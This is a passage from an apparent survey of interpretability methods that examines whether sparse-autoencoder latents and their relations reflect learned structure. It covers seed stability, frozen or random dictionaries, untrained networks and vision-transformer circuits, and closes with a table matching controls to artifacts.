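To study the depth latents, they blurred images, removed shadows, sharpened edges and distorted perspective, then grouped the latents by how their activations changed. The three groups responded to perspective, shadows and changes in texture, although many latents had mixed responses. This grouping doesn't depend on the latents' directions, so it is separate evidence that the depth latents respond to recognizable cues.

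### Can a linear projection create smoothness?

Applying principal component analysis (PCA) to DINOv2's activation vectors for the patches of one image, and showing the three main directions of variation as red, green and blue, produces smooth areas of color that follow the outlines of objects. Fel and colleagues argue that this smoothness must reflect real structure in the activation vectors, because PCA is linear and cannot create curvature.

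The argument is right about the activation vectors, but it doesn't show where their structure comes from. Suppose each patch in a row has a random vector, and an untrained layer replaces each vector with the average of itself and its two neighbors. Adjacent patches now share two of the three vectors in their averages, so their cosine similarity is about 2/3. It is about 1/3 for patches two steps apart and close to zero for more distant ones. When similarity falls with distance in this way, the main principal components are slow waves, for the same reason that the months form a circle. The PCA map would be smooth even though the network had learned nothing and the image contained only noise.

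Fel and colleagues tested whether the smoothness comes from information about a patch's position. Linear decoders could read a patch's exact position up to about layer 8, but not in later layers, where the position information shrinks to a two-dimensional plane. In the final maps, this plane corresponds mostly to the third to fifth components. The maps stayed smooth after the researchers removed the plane.

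Linearly decodable position therefore doesn't fully explain the maps. Smoothness in the photographs could still be part of the explanation, since a patch of fur usually lies next to more fur. Even a map of average patch colors would be fairly smooth and follow many outlines. Applying PCA to an untrained network would show how much of the structure comes from the images and the architecture, and using a mosaic of unrelated patches as input would show what remains when neighbors have nothing in common. The best sign of learned structure in the existing maps is that similar parts of different images get similar colors, which smoothness alone wouldn't produce.

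Fel and colleagues propose that each patch's vector is a sum of mixtures. One mixture might place it near "rabbit" among animals, and another near "brown" among colors. As support, they report that mixtures of only ten points can reconstruct an image's patches better than the SAE does. But they fit the ten points separately to each image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. They also prove that activations from a single layer generally don't determine the separate mixtures. For instance, a regular hexagon is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles, so its shape alone doesn't determine its components.

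### Circuits in vision transformers

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) built circuits of SAE latents for three vision transformers: DINOv2, CLIP (which learned from captioned images) and ViT (a standard classifier). For each image, they kept the last-layer latents that most affected the score of the correct class. They then worked backward, keeping the latents in each earlier layer that had the strongest estimated effect on those already chosen.

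They tested the circuits on 1,500 images, averaging over circuits of different sizes:

| | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score recovered by the circuit alone | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Score recovered by a random circuit | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Score lost when removing the circuit | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Score lost when removing a random circuit | 78.1% | 90.1% | 84.4% |

The circuits recover far more of the score than random circuits, which is good evidence that they contain latents the network uses. The drop in score when the circuits are removed is much weaker evidence, because removing random latents lowers the score nearly as much.

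Kim and colleagues tested whether circuits hold across images by measuring the overlap between circuits of 100 latents per layer and subtracting the overlap expected by chance. The overlap rose in later layers for two images of the same class but stayed low for images of different classes. These circuits therefore both recurred within a class and were specific to it, a combination that the circuits of whole components in language models lacked.

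However, each search starts from the score of the image's own class, so only images of the same class share a target. This alone could make late-layer circuits similar within a class. Tracing the "Granny Smith" score on pictures of other fruit would separate the effect of the target from that of the image.

An intervention provides stronger evidence. Many ImageNet photographs of freight cars contain graffiti, and the classifier partly relies on it. Kim and colleagues found a graffiti latent in the circuit of a single image and ablated it, then did the same for misleading latents in six other classes. The model's ability to tell real members of a class from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance, and overall accuracy barely changed. A method that uses all of a class's training images reached 0.917, so ablating latents found in single images achieved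 about four fifths of its gain. The latents' effects clearly extend beyond the images in which the researchers found them, although the classifier was already known to rely on misleading features for these seven classes.

Kim and colleagues also found curve detectors in ViT. Each responds to a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. In the circuit they traced for one of them, contrast latents feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors, much as in InceptionV1. This similarity is stronger evidence than the anecdotal evidence of 2020 because the two architectures differ so much, although the researchers knew which pattern to look for.

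### What images make easier and harder

The curve tests rely on graded changes that text rarely allows. A researcher can turn a curve by any angle while keeping its color and radius fixed, but there are no intermediate steps between "China" and "Spain". A researcher can also easily hide one part of an image and leave the rest in place, while deleting a word can break the grammar and move every later word.

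Masked regions have to be filled with replacement values. Li and Zhang used average values for photographs and zero for handwritten digits. Another choice could change every masked score and therefore every I(S), and a plain patch can add edges that weren't in the original. Testing every combination of regions also becomes impractical, because the number of runs doubles with each added region. Ten regions require 1,024 runs of the network, and DINOv2's 256 patches would require more than 10⁷⁷.

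Deciding what counts as the same relation is also harder with images than with text. The word "China" is easy to find in another text, but a patch in the same position may show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next. Li and Zhang's motorbike scans avoid this problem because people have marked the wheels and headlights. Kim and colleagues avoid it by averaging each latent over all patches, which also makes the circuits small enough to read. As a result, their circuits can't show whether two latents were active on the same object or at opposite ends of the image.

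## Replacing the dictionary or the network

Testing on new texts or images changes the inputs but not the SAE, and an SAE can produce a stable relation on its own. Suppose two latents have encoder directions 60 degrees apart, and each is active whenever the activation vector has a positive dot product with its direction. A researcher feeds them noise, meaning vectors that point in random directions. Each latent is active on half of the vectors, so if the two were independent, both would be active on a quarter. But both are active whenever the vector's projection onto the plane of the two directions falls within a 120-degree wedge, which happens for a third of the vectors. Phi is 0.33, and it will be about 0.33 on every later batch of noise.

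Activation vectors from real text spread less evenly, so phi would change somewhat between corpora. But the measured relation, R(i, j; D, W), depends on both the corpus D and the dictionary W, and the difference Δ compares two corpora using the same dictionary. To detect a relation that comes entirely from W, the researcher has to keep the same inputs and replace either the dictionary or the network that produces the activation vectors.

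### Matching the latents of two SAEs

The simplest replacement is an SAE with another seed. Its latents come in a different order, so the researcher first has to work out which latent in one SAE corresponds to which in the other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Here are some made-up cosines for two SAEs with three latents each:

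| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

If each A latent simply takes its nearest neighbor, A1 and A2 both take B1, and all three matches are above 0.7. The one-to-one pairing with the highest average is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3. Only two of these three are above 0.7, and the average is 0.75. So the same table gives 100 percent, 67 percent or 0.75, depending on the measure. (In real SAEs, the choice between nearest neighbors and one-to-one pairing makes little difference.)

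Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared if it has the same partner when matched by encoder directions as when matched by decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of them. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

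Some of these orphans have good labels. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with 0.865 accuracy. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE might never have found this latent.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reached a much more encouraging figure of 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest activations. This figure is the average cosine between matched decoder directions, not the share of latents that recurred. They used a smaller model and a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. For each type of SAE, they reported the settings that gave the highest consistency.

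These differences could reconcile the two results, but the findings on SAE design still conflict. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs the most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap among SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs. The L1 type also did better in the larger study described below, though it reconstructed the activations less well.

Rare latents recur less reliably. In the TopK SAEs, the average matched cosine was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. But a low score doesn't always mean the latents are wrong. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for artificial data with only 80 features, the latents matched the true features at 0.95 on average but matched latents from other runs at only 0.77. Several latents could match the same feature well, and different runs learned different ones.

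They also offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose a dictionary never produces the same vector from two different combinations of at most k latents. (The toy dictionary for China, capital city, music and cooking fails this condition when k is four, because all four together produce the same vector as none.) If two such dictionaries both rebuild a sufficiently varied set of vectors exactly, they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. The theorem uses a set of k·C(n, k)² vectors, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of n. For 16,384 latents and a k of only 2, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ vectors. These SAEs trained on 500 million tokens and reconstructed the vectors imperfectly. The theorem shows that agreement is possible but doesn't predict how much to expect.

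A relation between two latents can recur in a second SAE only if both latents do. If 30 percent of latents recur, independently of one another, only 9 percent of pairs can be tested there.

### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. For each of the 16,384 latents in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in 75 percent of them, but few latents were near that average. About 52 percent of the latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent.

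Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing even four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent and 32 percent, respectively. Longer training made more latents stable, but about 8 percent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

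A latent can fail to reappear because its direction is missing from the new dictionary, or because the new dictionary divides the same subspace differently, as with the weekday circle. The relations between latents can stay the same even then. Suppose two SAEs each have three latents in the same plane. Those of the first, A1 to A3, point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Those of the second, B1 to B3, are turned by 60 degrees and point at 60, 180 and 300. Both SAEs can rebuild every vector in the plane exactly:

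| Direction of the input | Active in the first SAE | Active in the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | A1 | B1 and B3 |
| 60° | A1 and A2 | B1 |
| 120° | A2 | B1 and B2 |
| 180° | A2 and A3 | B2 |
| 240° | A3 | B2 and B3 |
| 300° | A3 and A1 | B3 |

The closest latents across the two SAEs have a cosine of 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 no latent from one SAE reappears in the other. But the plane is the same, and so are the relations. The cosine between any two latents of the same SAE is −0.5, and if the six inputs are equally common, phi is −0.33 for every pair in both SAEs. Someone who compared only the relations would find perfect agreement between seeds, which would be good evidence for the plane but no evidence for the six labels.

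Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents nearly as well as the ones they came from. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their directions in one SAE worked about as well on another. In artificial data where 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane, the features outside the plane reappeared almost perfectly, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

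The real subspace is far larger than a plane. Its effective dimension (a count that gives less weight to directions with little variation) was about 60 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable latents. Part of this gap arises because there are about a fifth as many unstable latents as stable ones, and a smaller set of random directions also has a lower effective dimension. A random direction would keep about 60 percent of its squared length in a subspace that large, so some overlap between seeds is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence supports one mechanism for instability but doesn't show that every unstable latent arises this way. Some of the instability might come from curves that an SAE spreads over many latents.

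### Crowded latents and false matches

The threshold can also let through false matches. In the two SAEs for the weekday circle, the closest latents are 39 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.78. They would count as a match, although one is active from Tuesday to Thursday and the other from Monday to Wednesday. In a crowded region of the dictionary, some latent will usually be close enough to pass the threshold.

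This made a result in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) look suspicious at first. Crowded latents reappeared most reliably, although the researchers had expected isolated ones to. They measured crowding as a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Crowding alone ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 82 percent of the time, while activation frequency did so 61 percent of the time.

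To check the matches, Lim and colleagues rotated the second dictionary at random, which keeps every cosine within it but destroys any correspondence with the first. After the rotation, no latent had a match above 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which latents had the closest matches. They also compared the activations of matched latents token by token. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second best, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. This is good evidence that the latents in most matched pairs respond to the same thing, but not that they affect the network in the same way.

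Two aspects of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. Every run used the training data in the same order, which probably makes the seeds easier to match. Stability also depended heavily on how many latents could be active at once. It was 64 percent with 64 active latents and only 3 percent with 256, where most latents were never active.

### SAEs with anchored directions, other sizes and other data

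Researchers can try to prevent instability by constraining the dictionary. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Because averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors is impractical, the method first reduces the data to 32,000 cluster centers. A relaxed version lets each direction move slightly away from its average. On the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched directions from different runs was 0.93 for the relaxed version and 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE, with almost equal reconstruction quality.

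Some of this stability may come from the initialization. In the published pseudocode, each latent starts at one of the cluster centers, with no random element. If all the runs used the same centers, they started with the same dictionary, so it is less surprising that they ended with similar ones. Computing new centers from a different sample of images for each run would be a stricter test.

Two other results from Fel and colleagues don't depend on comparing seeds. The archetypal directions were closer to the directions that image classifiers use to recognize their categories. On collages of four objects, the best single latent for each object detected its presence with about 94 percent accuracy in DINOv2, compared with 81 percent for TopK. Always answering "absent" would be right 80 percent of the time, because each collage contained only four of 20 possible objects. It isn't clear that the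 method carries over to language, since Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text and could not get competitive reconstructions.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) varied the dictionary's size and training data. They argue that if a model has a fixed set of basic features, larger SAEs should recover more of them, starting with the most common. In two text-embedding models, about 70 percent of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in SAEs of all five larger sizes, up to 131,000 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their latents, while principal component analysis mostly found no shared directions. Training a new SAE on new text is a better test than running an old one on it, because the dictionary can change.

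The same theory predicts that if a general latent disappears as the dictionary grows, it should return when the dictionary grows further. Peng and colleagues found cases of this in hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. An "animal" latent missing at one dictionary size might therefore be present at another.

But all these SAEs minimize similar losses. The toy SAE's invented latent for China's capital lowers the loss with any seed, and so does letting a "short" latent fire in place of the latent for words beginning with S. Agreement between seeds makes it unlikely that a latent is an accident of the starting point, but it can't rule out a bias that all the runs share.

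### A partly random dictionary

Another approach is to prevent part of the SAE from learning and see which scores suffer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such baselines. One fixes the decoder directions at random values, and another does the same with the encoder directions. In the third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for one type of SAE in Gemma 2 2B:

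| | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 on label accuracy, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They stress that they are criticizing the scores, not rejecting SAEs.

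The closest results come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction leaves a perpendicular part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which training can point anywhere, so a latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these latents have practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary feature's exact direction, but a partial match could be enough for many tasks.

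Another weakness of the label score as a test of the decoder is that it depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder, so its good labels are expected. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline, and only about 30 percent of its latents had a label score above 0.7. That is still a lot for random directions, and it fits the finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that people see patterns in the top sentences for most random directions in BERT.

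Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city. The score averages success at changing the target and success at leaving everything else unchanged, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, and the fully trained SAE scored only 0.527. The frozen decoder in the table exceeds 0.5 by about a quarter as much as the trained SAE does. Across models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on editing and in 21 of 30 on predicting concepts. Training therefore improves these scores, but by less than one might expect if they mainly measured whether an SAE had discovered features.

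Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while another design recovered 3 of the 3,200.

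This clearly shows that good reconstruction doesn't imply the right features, but the percentages may not apply to language models. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features add noise of roughly √20 × 0.1, or 45 percent of one feature's strength. For 160 active latents in Gemma 2 2B, the same estimate gives 26 percent. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

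### An untrained network

The baselines above still use activations from a trained network. To find out what training contributed, researchers can replace the network with one that has random weights. Heap and colleagues took this idea from a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. If a map looks the same after someone randomizes the classifier's weights, it can't explain what the classifier learned.

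Heap and colleagues applied the check to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had the weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance, either throughout the network or everywhere except the vectors that represent individual tokens. In another control, they kept the trained network but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

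Label scores for this last control were near chance, while scores for the random networks were often close to those for the trained network, especially in the larger models. Unlike this control, the random networks kept a fixed vector for each token, so an SAE could learn a latent for a particular word and a labeling model could describe it.

The latents of the trained and random networks differed in how widely their activity was spread over tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread with the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of a latent's activity on each token. The entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In the random networks, it was usually lower and did not show this rise.

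One reply is that the SAEs were working properly, because a random network preserves structure in its inputs. Multiplying an activation vector Σ fᵢdᵢ by a random matrix keeps the strengths fᵢ but changes the directions dᵢ, so an SAE can still find the features.

Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They also found that small random networks made unstructured noise easier to describe sparsely, so some of the sparsity may come from the architecture. They leave open which effect matters more.

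The reply defends the SAE but not the claim that the network learned the feature. A latent for the word "court" in an untrained network can have a correct label and reflect something real about the text, even though the network never learned it. The result also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess transcripts in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

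Stability across seeds did separate the trained network from the random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although many labels still scored well. This makes seed stability a useful addition to label scores, but the collapse may be due to the size of the dictionaries. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and the dictionaries had 16,384 latents. If the latents in a random network mostly respond to single tokens, different seeds may have covered different tokens. Repeating the comparison with a dictionary large enough to cover every token would test this.

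Preserved input structure is a serious problem for co-activation. Suppose the latents for court names and Latin phrases each respond to a few tokens. An untrained network could support the same two latents, and they would activate together in the same legal passages. Phi would again be 0.19 and just as stable across corpora. Stable co-activation is therefore evidence of learning only if it is clearly stronger than in an untrained network, or different in kind.

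### Which control rules out which artifact

Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 2*, argues that researchers should establish that features are stable across runs before studying the causal relations between them. This is sensible for any relation between named latents. But the two SAEs that shared a plane had identical relations and no latents in common, so a relation can also be stable as a property of a subspace.

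To apply the seed test to a relation between particular latents, a researcher would match the latents of two SAEs, keep the pairs in which both latents have a match, and measure the relation in each SAE on the same texts. Randomly chosen matched pairs would provide the baseline. The studies discussed here mostly used new seeds and random dictionaries to test single latents, subspaces or whole dictionaries, while their tests of relations relied more on shuffling and random directions:

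| Control | Source of artifact that it makes unlikely | Where these studies applied it |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs, same SAE or network | A peculiarity of the data sample | Labels of single neurons; relations in circuits |
| Shuffled labels or groups | Coincidence and group size; also the analyst's choices, if every step is repeated | Relations: co-activation groups, simplices, word geometry |
| Random directions or rotations | The geometry of high-dimensional space | Labels of single directions; relations: co-activation groups, additive effects |
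| SAE with another seed | The SAE's starting point | Single latents and subspaces |
| SAE with another size or training set | The dictionary's size or its training data | Single latents |
| Partly random dictionary | Scores that don't require learned directions | Single latents and whole dictionaries |
| Network with another seed | Accidents of the network's training | Relations: connection weights in toy models, interactions between image regions |
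| Untrained network | Structure in the inputs or the architecture | Single latents; relations: word geometry, image interactions, causal matching with flexible maps |
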